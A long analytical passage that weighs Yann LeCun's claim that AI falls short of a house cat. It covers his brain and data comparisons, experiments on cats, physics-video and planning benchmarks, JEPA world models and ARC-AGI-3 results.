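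They are also wary of sceptics who argue from strange mistakes. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", partly because they received the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. In an old riddle, a boy's father has died and a surgeon says "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother, but models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", although it was Noah who took them. A single failure of this kind is weak evidence that an ability is missing. The Manhattan experiment is much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the conditions systematically and could see what the model had learned in place of a map.

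Some deflationary views have held up because they do not claim that models are incapable. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" in a passage that Grzankowski quotes, but he adds that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that a model has never seen. He warns that words such as "believes" and "thinks", which people learned to use about each other, may mislead them about a very different kind of thing.

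Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made perhaps the best recent case for playing down AI in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argue that a language model is more like writing, print, markets or bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered, than like an intelligent agent. In their view, talk of a coming superintelligence distracts from the important questions of who benefits and what happens to the people whose work supplies the information.

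Their account fits models' dependence on human text, and it is compatible with nearly everything researchers have found inside networks, since a cultural technology could contain a model of an Othello board. It fits less well with a system like R1-Zero, which learned some of its methods by trial and error, or with an agent that works alone for hours and decides what to do next. It also gives little reason to worry less about risk. Markets and bureaucracies have no minds, but they pursue results, are hard to switch off, and have done great harm when nobody was controlling them.

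## 2024: What the cat comparison says in detail

### The post and the interview

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Sutskever had led a team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that controlling such systems was an urgent problem. LeCun replied that this work could wait until somebody had "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat.

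That October, *The Wall Street Journal* columnist Christopher Mims quoted the post in an interview with LeCun headlined "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reproduces long passages from the interview. LeCun said that human-level AI could easily take decades and that today's dominant approach would not produce it. TechSpot reports that when Mims asked whether AI might become clever enough to threaten humanity, LeCun answered, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." Bengio told the newspaper that he hoped LeCun was right, but said governments should be involved because competition and the profit motive alone would not protect the public.

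The post is about designs, while the headline is about existing systems. The post's standard is also very low, and LeCun had arguably met it himself. His 2022 paper describes a machine meant to learn and plan as he thinks cats do. Nobody had built the machine, but the paper is surely the beginning of a hint of a design.

### Four abilities

In the interview, LeCun credits cats with four things that he says today's leading models lack, including Meta's own: an internal model of how the physical world works, a memory that lasts, a degree of reasoning, and the ability to plan. He had given Fridman nearly the same list in March 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and called all four essential to intelligence in humans and animals. The slides for a seminar at New York University, LeCun's *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), add some detail:

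- A system should learn its world model from its senses, for example by picking up everyday physics from video.
- Its memory should be large and work by association, so that one thing brings back another.
- Reasoning means inventing solutions to problems the system has not seen before.
- Planning means choosing actions that will achieve an objective.

In LeCun's theory, the first ability supports the last two, because planning and reasoning both mean searching through a world model's predictions. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview by an investor in AMI Labs, LeCun says language models "just produce an answer, a token". If he is right that they have no world model, they lack three of the four abilities for the same reason.

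He has stated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. He told Fridman that language models had none of these abilities, or had them only "in a very primitive way". At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he said that cats can do "some level of reasoning", much better than the biggest models can, which implies that the models can reason a little. The *Journal* reported that the models had none of the four abilities.

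A single clear case of a language model planning would refute the claim that models can't plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku provided a small example when it chose the word "rabbit" before writing its line of verse, which Anthropic published only five months after the interview. The claim that cats plan better is much harder to refute, because somebody would have to measure cats and models on the same scale.

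LeCun sometimes makes a narrower comparison. In the World Economic Forum panel *Debating Technology*, he says, "we don't have robots that can do what a cat can do". A robot has a body, so this avoids comparing a whole animal with a text program. The claim is also easy to check. No robot on sale in 2024 could jump onto an unfamiliar bookcase, squeeze behind it and come down again without breaking anything.

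### Hassabis and others

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was the most prominent person to use the same comparison in 2024. At a conference in London in July, the former British prime minister Tony Blair asked him about progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. "We're still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system," Hassabis replied, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*. The words "as a general system" limit the claim to breadth of ability. The headline refers to IQ, but Hassabis did not mention it in the remark, and IQ has no meaning for a cat.

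He used the comparison to mark a stage on the way to AGI, which he was trying to build. Landi's *AI 'has potential to be one of biggest inventions'* (2024) quotes him saying in the same conversation that the technology could be "unbelievably transformative". He had also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so he evidently thought the risk was worth discussing even with AI below the level of a cat. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that less than two years later he said AGI could arrive within four years or sooner and that society had only a few years left to prepare.

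In 2024, LeCun and Hassabis both said that AI was less intelligent than a cat, but they disagreed about most of what this implied. LeCun expected human-level AI to take a long time and require a new kind of system. Hassabis was more optimistic, as were other executives who did not compare AI to animals. TechSpot's article on LeCun's interview also cited forecasts from Huang, who expected AGI within five years, and Altman, who thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

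Other writers also used the cat comparison. The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on EconLog the day after the interview appeared, quoted the post and the four abilities in an argument that governments should leave AI alone. Most of his argument is about the failings of governments and would apply equally to an AI system much cleverer than a cat. IBM, whose cat simulation had caused a quarrel in 2009, published Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, which opens with the line "Your house cat might be smarter than ChatGPT". The article uses the comparison to introduce research on world models and does not dismiss the technology.

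### Counting connections

In Dubai, LeCun also compared the size of a language model with the size of a cat's brain. According to Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he said that a cat has about 800 million neurons and 2,000 times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. That makes 1.6 trillion synapses. He equated synapses with parameters and said that the largest language models had about as many parameters as a cat has synapses. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, about a ninth of the cat's synapse count. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but Observer repeats a report that it combines eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion.

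If these figures are right, they help LeCun's case, because a system as large as a cat's brain that still can't do what a cat does must be missing something other than size. Hinton had drawn a different lesson from similar arithmetic on *60 Minutes* in 2023. He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more than any person, which suggested that they had a better way of learning. LeCun was thinking of what cats do well and Hinton of what chatbots do well, and counting connections can't settle which test is better.

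The number of neurons in a cat's brain is uncertain. In a 2017 comparison of carnivores' brains, Débora Jardim-Messeder, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex and about 1.2 billion in its whole brain. They dissolved the tissue and counted the neurons' nuclei in samples of the liquid. LeCun's figure of 800 million is closer to the 763 million that IBM's researchers assumed for the cortex alone in 2009. IBM also assumed 8,000 synapses per neuron, four times LeCun's figure.

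| Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million (cortex, 2017 count) | 2,000 | 0.5 trillion |
| 800 million (LeCun) | 2,000 | 1.6 trillion |
| 250 million (cortex, 2017 count) | 8,000 | 2 trillion |
| 763 million (cortex, IBM) | 8,000 | 6.1 trillion |

Published estimates therefore imply anywhere from half a trillion to six trillion connections in the cortex. Connections in the rest of the brain are even harder to estimate, because most of its neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only about four inputs each. A language model's size is also ambiguous. DeepSeek's R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and either number could be used in the comparison.

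A parameter multiplies a signal by a fixed number, whereas a synapse can grow stronger or weaker within a fraction of a second or over years, and chemicals released in the brain alter many synapses at once. The receiving neuron also does more than add up its signals. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to do it well. These differences suggest that a cat's brain can do more with each connection than a language model can.

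Other differences favour the machine. LeCun's convolutional networks apply one small set of parameters to every part of an image, while an eye and brain need separate synapses for each part of the view. A language model likewise applies the same parameters to every token it processes. A single parameter can therefore do the work of thousands of synapses. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so a model with as many parameters as a cat has synapses does not necessarily have a cat's capacity.

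### Counting bytes

In his other calculation, LeCun compares the data a language model trains on with what a young child sees. He uses it to support his claim that text alone contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works.

LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for his Harvard lecture, gives all the assumptions behind that year's version of the comparison. A language model trains on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have 2 million fibres between them, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, for a total of about 1,150 terabytes over the four years. The child has therefore seen more than 50 times as much data as the model, and overtakes it after about 300 hours awake.

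By September 2025 the gap had almost disappeared from his slides. He was still using the new version in a November 2026 interview, described in IT之家's Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: AI trained on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence", 2026).

| | March 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
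| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes | 60–90 terabytes, rounded to 100 |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerves, bytes per second | 20 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Total vision | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes | 115 terabytes, rounded to 100 |
| Vision compared with text | 58 times | 1.3 times | about equal |

Most of the change comes from LeCun's new assumption that each fibre from the eye carries 1 byte a second instead of 10, which alone cuts the child's lead from 58 times to about 6. The rest comes from tripling the number of tokens and counting 3 bytes for each. Developers had started to train on more text. Meta used about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023 and more than 30 trillion for Llama 4 in 2025.

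The new figure for the eye is better than the old one. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That is 1.25 million bytes a second, or about 1 byte a second for each fibre.

LeCun originally calculated that a child had seen 50 times more data than the model, and concluded that text was not enough. His corrected figures make the two amounts equal, but he draws the same conclusion. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) still puts the child ahead in its headline. The corrected figures do support a narrower claim, that anyone who wants much more data will find it in video. The model's data already includes most publicly available text and would take a person about 400,000 years to read, whereas the child's data takes four years to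 see. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes.

(The reading time is a little too long. The 2025 slides give 450,000 years for someone who reads 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day, but that treats every token as a word. With the 20 trillion words given on the same slide, it would take about 300,000 years.)

### Bytes and useful information

A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. By LeCun's formula, a child who looks at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, thousands of times as many as a physics textbook contains. Fridman made this objection in 2024, saying that language is "already very compressed" and asking whether it might contain enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun answered that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, though a simulated one might do, and that language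 is only an approximate representation of what people perceive. That may be true, but it is an argument about the kind of information in text and doesn't justify the comparison of amounts.

His better reply, which Le's *Model Distillation* (2025) records in a set of notes, is that video is more redundant than text, but this kind of training needs redundancy. A network that learns by filling in missing pieces can succeed only if the rest of the data contains clues to them. Random noise has the most information per byte because it cannot be compressed, but a network can learn nothing from it. A video of a ball rolling behind a sofa is highly predictable, and a system could learn from it that objects still exist when out of sight. This is a good reason to train on video, and also a reason to stop counting bytes, because neither the raw nor the compressed size of the data shows how much a system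 can learn from it.

Other ways of counting give very different results. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, judging by tasks such as typing and solving puzzles. At that rate a child would process about 72 megabytes in four years, less than a millionth of the text in LeCun's comparison. That is surely too low as a measure of learning, since people take in more than they act on. Frank (2023) counts words instead, and puts a rough upper bound of 400 million on what a literate 20-year-old has heard and read. LeCun's 20 trillion words are 50,000 times as many. Frank adds that a language model trained on a human amount of text manages at best incoherent, "autocomplete"-like behaviour, while even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game.

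The comparison of word counts is the strongest evidence for LeCun's general view, because it shows that children need something besides text, or a better way of learning, to do so much with so little. It doesn't show that the missing ingredient is a lot of visual data. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post, estimates from memory that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual. If so, a child who is blind from birth gets about 1 terabyte in four years by LeCun's method, a small fraction of what a language model gets. Blind children still learn to talk, reason and find their way around a room by touching things, listening and moving about, which suggests that acting on the world may matter more than the amount of data.

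Figures for cats support the same conclusion. Each of a cat's optic nerves has roughly 160,000 fibres, far fewer than a human's. At 1 byte a second for each fibre, a cat that is awake for 10 hours a day takes in about 4 terabytes through its eyes in its first year. That is about a twentieth of the amount of text given in the 2025 slides, yet by then the cat can hunt. LeCun's calculation doesn't account for evolution, which gives a cat much of what it needs before it opens its eyes, or for a kitten's ability to choose what to touch.

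### What cats can do in experiments

The Harvard slides state that "any house cat can plan complex actions", and the 2025 slides change this to "highly complex" actions. Neither set cites an experiment on cats to support the claim. Psychologists have been testing cats since the 1890s, and their results are more mixed than LeCun's remarks suggest.

Cats know that a hidden object still exists, which psychologists call object permanence. In studies in Quebec from the 1980s, François Doré and colleagues let cats watch an experimenter move a toy behind a screen, and adult cats went to the right screen. In a harder version, the experimenter put the toy in a small container, moved the container behind a screen, secretly left the toy there and showed the cat the empty container. Most children can work out by about the age of two that the toy must be behind the screen, but Doré's cats usually failed.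 Claude Dumas later used a test closer to hunting, in which the object disappeared while the cat was walking around a barrier to reach it, and cats did better.

Cats can also predict an object from a sound. In 2016, Saho Takagi and colleagues at Kyoto University tested 30 cats with a closed container and an electromagnet, which let them control whether objects inside rattled and whether they fell out. An experimenter shook the container and then turned it over. The result matched the sound in half of the trials, when an object fell out after a rattle or nothing fell out after silence. The cats looked longer when the result didn't match, as babies do when something surprises them. Takagi's team concluded that cats understand in some way that a noise has a cause. The cats could also have learned from experience that rattles and objects go together, without knowing why. Either explanation involves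 predicting what will happen next, which is what LeCun wants from a world model.

Cats' memory depends heavily on the task. In 2006 Sylvain Fiset and Doré trained 24 cats to find an object they had seen disappear behind one of four boxes, then made them wait before searching. Accuracy fell quickly over the first 30 seconds, though after a minute the cats still did better than chance. In another test by Takagi's group, cats ate from some of several bowls and left the room for 15 minutes. The researchers replaced all the bowls with empty ones, and when the cats came back they spent longer at the places where they had not eaten. Cats also remember obstacles well. David McVea and Keir Pearson at the University of Alberta stopped cats after only their front legs had stepped over a low barrier, and quietly removed the barrier while the cats ate. Up to ten minutes later, the cats lifted their back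 legs high enough to clear the missing barrier.

The clearest failure is in choosing which string to pull. In 2009 Emma Whitt, Britta Osthaus and colleagues tied a treat to a string and put the treat out of reach of 15 cats. All of them learned to pull a single string. When the researchers laid two strings side by side, with a treat on only one, no cat consistently chose the right string. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong one and the rest did no better than chance. The researchers found no evidence that cats understood what the string did. The cats may not have tried very hard, since a wrong choice lost them only a treat, but the test is about as simple as a test of physical cause and effect can be.

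Cats supplied the classic evidence for learning without reasoning. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. They scratched and bit at everything until they happened to do the right thing. One cat took 160 seconds to get out on its first attempt and about 7 seconds after two dozen attempts. Thorndike saw no sudden drop in escape times, which he would have expected if the cats had understood how the door worked, and concluded that cats learn by trial and error. LeCun often complains that machines depend on trial and error too.

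There is less research on planning. Bruno Poucet and colleagues found in 1983 that cats choosing between detours around a barrier took account of both the length of a path and how directly it led towards the goal. This is planning over a few metres, and no experiment has shown a cat planning anything like LeCun's trip to Paris, which involves several levels of smaller decisions.

These results don't show that cats are stupid. Cats are difficult to test and often walk away, and the tests leave out most of what is impressive about them, such as landing on a narrow fence or stalking a bird through long grass. The experiments support LeCun on physical prediction and some kinds of memory, but much less on reasoning and planning.

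### Whether "cat level" is a standard

LeCun has not published a list of tasks that would show a machine had reached the level of a cat. A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* asked what he meant by "cat-level" and "dog-level", and could only suggest that one of his slides might help. He has also changed the animal, using a rat in 2017 and a dog, a cat and a rat at different times in 2023. In December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* summarised his view as saying that the hardest problem in AI is to reach the level of a dog. In the 2017 comparison of carnivores, a dog's cortex had about twice as many neurons as a cat's, while a brown bear had about the same number as a cat in a much larger brain. LeCun seems to use rats, cats and dogs alike to mean any mammal that gets around competently without language.

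That is a reasonable way to describe a research goal, which is how he used the cat in 2022. A researcher who wants robots to move and learn more like animals doesn't have to define exactly when that goal has been reached. But if people are to wait until somebody has a design that rivals a cat before they worry about AI, they have to be able to recognise that design when it comes.

Researchers could turn the experiments into a standard for robots. For example, a robot would have to find a toy behind one of four boxes after 30 seconds, and react when a container rattled but turned out to be empty. Engineers could probably train a robot to pass any one of these tests, but few people would then call it as intelligent as a cat. LeCun has in mind a single system that can do all of them, along with many other things nobody trained it to do. A fair test would therefore use tasks the engineers had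 not seen, in unfamiliar rooms, and compare the robot's scores with those of real cats.

LeCun's slides come closest to this with a chart by the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux, which shows roughly when babies come to understand that objects persist, that unsupported things fall and that other people have goals. Researchers can test each of these, and some have since adapted such tests for AI systems. But the chart covers the first 14 months of human life, and nobody has drawn up an equivalent for kittens.

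## 2024 to 2026: Tests of physical understanding, memory and planning

### Possible and impossible videos

Dupoux, whose chart of infant development appears in LeCun's slides, also helped turn some of its milestones into a test for AI systems. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,416 videos made with a video-game engine, each about ten seconds long. Half show something impossible, such as an object that vanishes while out of sight, changes shape, jumps from one place to another or passes through something solid.

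The videos come in sets of four, which makes it hard to pass by noticing superficial cues. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In one possible video it hits a brick and changes direction, and in the other there is no brick and it carries straight on. The two impossible videos swap these endings. Each movement of the ball appears once in a possible video and once in an impossible one, so a viewer must consider the brick to tell them apart.

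Three people rated each video for plausibility, and the majority was right 96% of the time on the main set. The researchers asked chatbots that accept video whether each clip was plausible. Systems that predict video without using words can't answer that question, so the researchers borrowed a method from research on babies, who look longer at events they don't expect. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, researchers treat a system's prediction error as its "surprise" and check whether the error is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

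| | Original IntPhys test | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta, video) | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, chatbot) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA (Meta, video) | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, chatbot) | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos (Nvidia, video) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

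The held-out set has only 344 videos, so a score of 56% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The main-set scores are slightly too high, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

The drop in scores from the old test to the new one is more informative than the low scores themselves. Meta's first V-JEPA had almost mastered the original IntPhys, which used simple scenes and a fixed camera. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports that Cosmos scored 98 to 100% in each of the old test's three categories. It also reports that a system called DINO-world was always right about whether an object had enough support to stay up, and always wrong about collisions, where guessing would have scored 50%. Like the language models that do arithmetic with partial methods, these systems seem to have learned some regularities and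 missed others.

In IntPhys 2, objects stay hidden for longer and the camera often moves. The video systems could typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, so an object could drop out of a system's input before it was due to reappear. Limited memory may therefore explain some of the failures.

A second test from 2025, MVP, uses pairs of nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite answers, and gives credit only for getting both right. People scored 93% and the best open model scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that even well-designed tests can't fully separate knowledge of physics from a general ability to follow changes over time.

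All these scores come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, not the leading models of late 2026, and scores on other tests have since risen from almost nothing to nearly perfect within months. The tests do show that LeCun was right about the models available in 2025, and that his own group's system did hardly any better than a chatbot.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* bears on LeCun's claim that children learn physics by watching. It trained V-JEPA on recordings from cameras worn by three young children, and the model's score on IntPhys 2 did not improve significantly. This is a weak test, since the recordings last less than 500 hours and LeCun puts a child's visual experience by the age of four at 16,000 hours. Still, the result suggests that footage from a child's point of view is not enough by itself to make up for a small amount of data.

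### Language models in an animal laboratory

Cats show what they know by acting, which a test based on watching videos doesn't measure. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues at the University of Cambridge gave language models control of an agent in Animal-AI, a simulated room in which researchers can reproduce experiments on animals. The agent has to reach food, which in some tasks means walking around a barrier, keeping track of food that has rolled out of sight or using an object as a tool. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received pictures of what the agent could see and answered with commands to turn or move forward.

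The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. The comparison drew on an earlier study, in which 52 children aged six to ten beat AI systems from a 2019 competition on tasks involving detours and hidden objects. Children and machines both did badly at using tools.

The study used tasks from animal research but did not test any cats. A model that does worse than a six-year-old may still do better than a cat, because most two-year-olds can pass a hidden-object test that cats usually fail. The models may also have failed for reasons largely unrelated to understanding objects, such as misjudging a distance in a still picture. The study did show that researchers can put a language model and an animal through nearly the same experiment. Checking LeCun's comparison would require such an experiment with cats, and no one has run one.

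### How JEPA learns from video

LeCun thinks most video systems do badly because they try to predict too much. In the conversation with LeCun and Manyika, he describes the common approach as an attempt to "tokenize the world", in which engineers cut each frame into small squares and train a model to predict them as if they were words. He says scientists avoid this problem by choosing what to leave out. With the ideal gas law, for example, they can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

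JEPA is meant to learn for itself which details to leave out. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, in the following way:

1. The training program cuts a short clip into small blocks and hides many of them.
2. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise them.
3. A second encoder produces embeddings for the whole clip, including the hidden blocks.
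4. A predictor network uses the embeddings of the visible blocks to estimate those of the hidden ones.
5. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the estimates more accurate. It does not train the second encoder directly, but keeps it as a running average of recent versions of the first.

The running average makes it harder for the two encoders to collapse, that is, to produce the same embedding for every clip. A newer method penalizes embeddings that aren't spread out evenly in all directions across different clips. Using the same embedding for every clip would then incur a large penalty, even though that embedding is perfectly predictable.

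So far the system can only process video. To turn it into a world model in LeCun's sense, Meta kept the encoder, which had been trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The recordings included data on the arms' movements, so the predictor learned to estimate how a movement would change the next camera image.

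The robot plans from a picture of the result its operator wants. A program tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and favours those whose predicted outcome has an embedding close to that of the picture. After the program refines the best sequences, the robot makes the first movement, and the program plans again from the new camera image. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan.

Meta tested this in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded movements, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Planning inside a learned world model therefore worked on a real robot, three years after LeCun proposed it without experiments. But the researchers also had to supply pictures of the stages in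 between, such as the arm holding the cup. V-JEPA 2 could not divide a task into such stages itself, an ability LeCun considers essential.

### World models and language models combined

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend this work, and other researchers have adopted the method. In March 2026 LeCun, Balestriero and colleagues at other institutions published LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters that learns directly from video and can be trained on one graphics card within hours.

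Two papers from November 2026 apply JEPA to robots that follow written instructions. *JEPA Dots* (2026) reports a success rate of 84.9% for its system on a set of simulated tasks, compared with 69 to 70% for systems that used a newer version of V-JEPA 2 without the paper's additions. On the longest tasks, the system's success rate fell to 64.8%. SmolVLA, a small robot model built from a language model, scored about the same (63.0%) under somewhat different conditions.

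*La-JEPA* (2026) tested a compact system on 20 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It succeeded 95.2% of the time in tidy scenes, but only 56.5% when lighting, clutter, table height and other conditions varied. Training on 30 additional tasks lowered its success rate on the original 20 to 49.9% in the varied scenes. A rival that combines JEPA with the language model Qwen2.5 scored about 80% in tidy scenes and 37% in varied ones.

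The simulated tasks are far simpler than a real kitchen, so the drop in varied scenes matters more than the high score in tidy ones. A cat, by comparison, can usually jump onto a new table if it can jump onto a familiar one. These systems also make the choice LeCun presents between language models and world models less clear-cut, because they need to both interpret instructions and predict what a movement will do.

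### A small model against one 660 times larger

On 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, in which they report that a text model with 109 million parameters did better than Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an influencer who responded on X that LeCun had been right.

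The paper measures how closely a text model's arrangement of captions matches an image model's arrangement of the pictures they describe. Each model gives every item an embedding, which works like a position on a map, with similar items close together. The test uses 1,024 images and their captions. For each caption, the researchers list the ten nearest captions on the text model's map. They then list the ten pictures nearest to the caption's own picture on the map of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and count how many of the ten captions describe one of those ten pictures.

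| Text model | Parameters | What it learned from | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, paired texts | 109 million | Different texts about the same image | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Next-token prediction | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | Next-token prediction | 1.51 |
| Same small network | 109 million | Next-token prediction | 1.11 |
| JEPA, single texts | 109 million | Two damaged copies of one text | 0.88 |
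| Chance | – | – | 0.1 |

The small model learned from texts paired with 940 million web images. These were the text from each image's web page and two descriptions by an AI captioning program, and training moved the embeddings of each image's texts closer together. "A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" could describe the same photograph but share few words, so a network can match them only by representing the scene. Next-token prediction trains a network to continue a text. The continuation shares the author's style and vocabulary with the earlier text as well as its subject, so the network also learns a lot about wording.

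The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" in the title is a 2024 proposal that models trained on different kinds of data come to share one representation of the world as they grow. Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of it for an idealised case. If two JEPAs, one trained on pictures and the other on text, learn from pairs that connect the same scenes, they end up with the same representation, except that one may be rotated relative to the other. In practice the match is far from perfect, and even the best text model shares fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours with a vision model.

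JEPA's advantage in the table came from combining it with paired descriptions, so the table doesn't show that JEPA is better than next-token prediction in general. A JEPA that learned from damaged copies of single texts did worse than the next-token predictor. In a smaller experiment, giving a next-token predictor two captions of the same image barely helped it. The advantage also varied between training runs. One of four runs, with a different setting, scored only 1.21, though the average of 1.68 was still ahead of Qwen.

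The result is some evidence against LeCun's claim that text contains too little information about the world. The winning model, a small network, learned only from text, and its map matched the pictures better than the maps of much larger models did. But it owes part of its success to captions generated from the images by a program built on Llama 3, a language model that predicts the next token.

A better map of captions is useful for finding pictures that match a description. After the researchers used 30,000 captioned pictures to work out the rotation between the two maps, the small model chose the right caption out of 1,000 for nearly half of the test images. But the model produces only lists of numbers and can't answer a question or write a sentence. The test involves no reasoning, and the paper's theory excludes JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun wants to use for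 planning.

### Planning on paper

Computer programs have made plans since the 1960s, so researchers have an established way to test planning. Many problems in PlanBench, a set of tests from 2022, involve coloured blocks on a table. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacks into another. A program then checks whether the plan works.

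GPT-4 solved about 35% of these problems. In September 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98%. When they renamed the actions without changing the logic, so that "pick up" became "attack", for example, o1-preview solved 53%, while earlier models had solved at most about 5%. It therefore relied partly on familiar words but could also plan without them. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 moves.

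A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on 360 harder problems of several kinds. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204. When the researchers disguised the names in the problems, GPT-5 solved 152, while LAMA did as well as before because it doesn't use the meanings of names. GPT-5 came out a month before LeCun told the September 2025 seminar that autoregressive models were doomed. By this measure, it could already plan about as well as a specialised program when the names made sense.

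### Games with no instructions

PlanBench gives the model the rules, whereas LeCun's objection is that a cat can work out for itself what its actions do. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes much closer to testing this. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them not public. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few actions to choose from, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. At launch, ARC Prize (2026), the non-profit behind the test, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI.

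*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that scores each level by how many actions the player takes. It divides the number a good human player needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions on a level that a person finished in 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the person scores 25%. A slow success can therefore score almost as low as a failure. But early models also often failed outright, and on some games none got past the first level.

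By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* how much scores depended on the way people used such models. Their software, Schema, has a model write a small program that describes how a game works, check it against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the 25 public games without further training either model.

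OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on hidden games when the model could keep its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% when it could keep only notes. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote out the rules of each game in logical form and made up a shorthand to track where things were. With notes only, a full run cost about $26,000 at the highest setting and $48,000 at a medium one, because the model thought longer before each move at the highest setting and needed fewer moves.

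Astra's written rules fit LeCun's definition of a world model, because they predict what an action will do and the model can use them to plan. LeCun told Manyika that language models must be trained for all the situations they may encounter. That claim is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect score on games that are not public. He could reply that a system that writes, tests and revises rules is no longer a pure language model, but this would defend a claim about the network, when people worry about the whole system.

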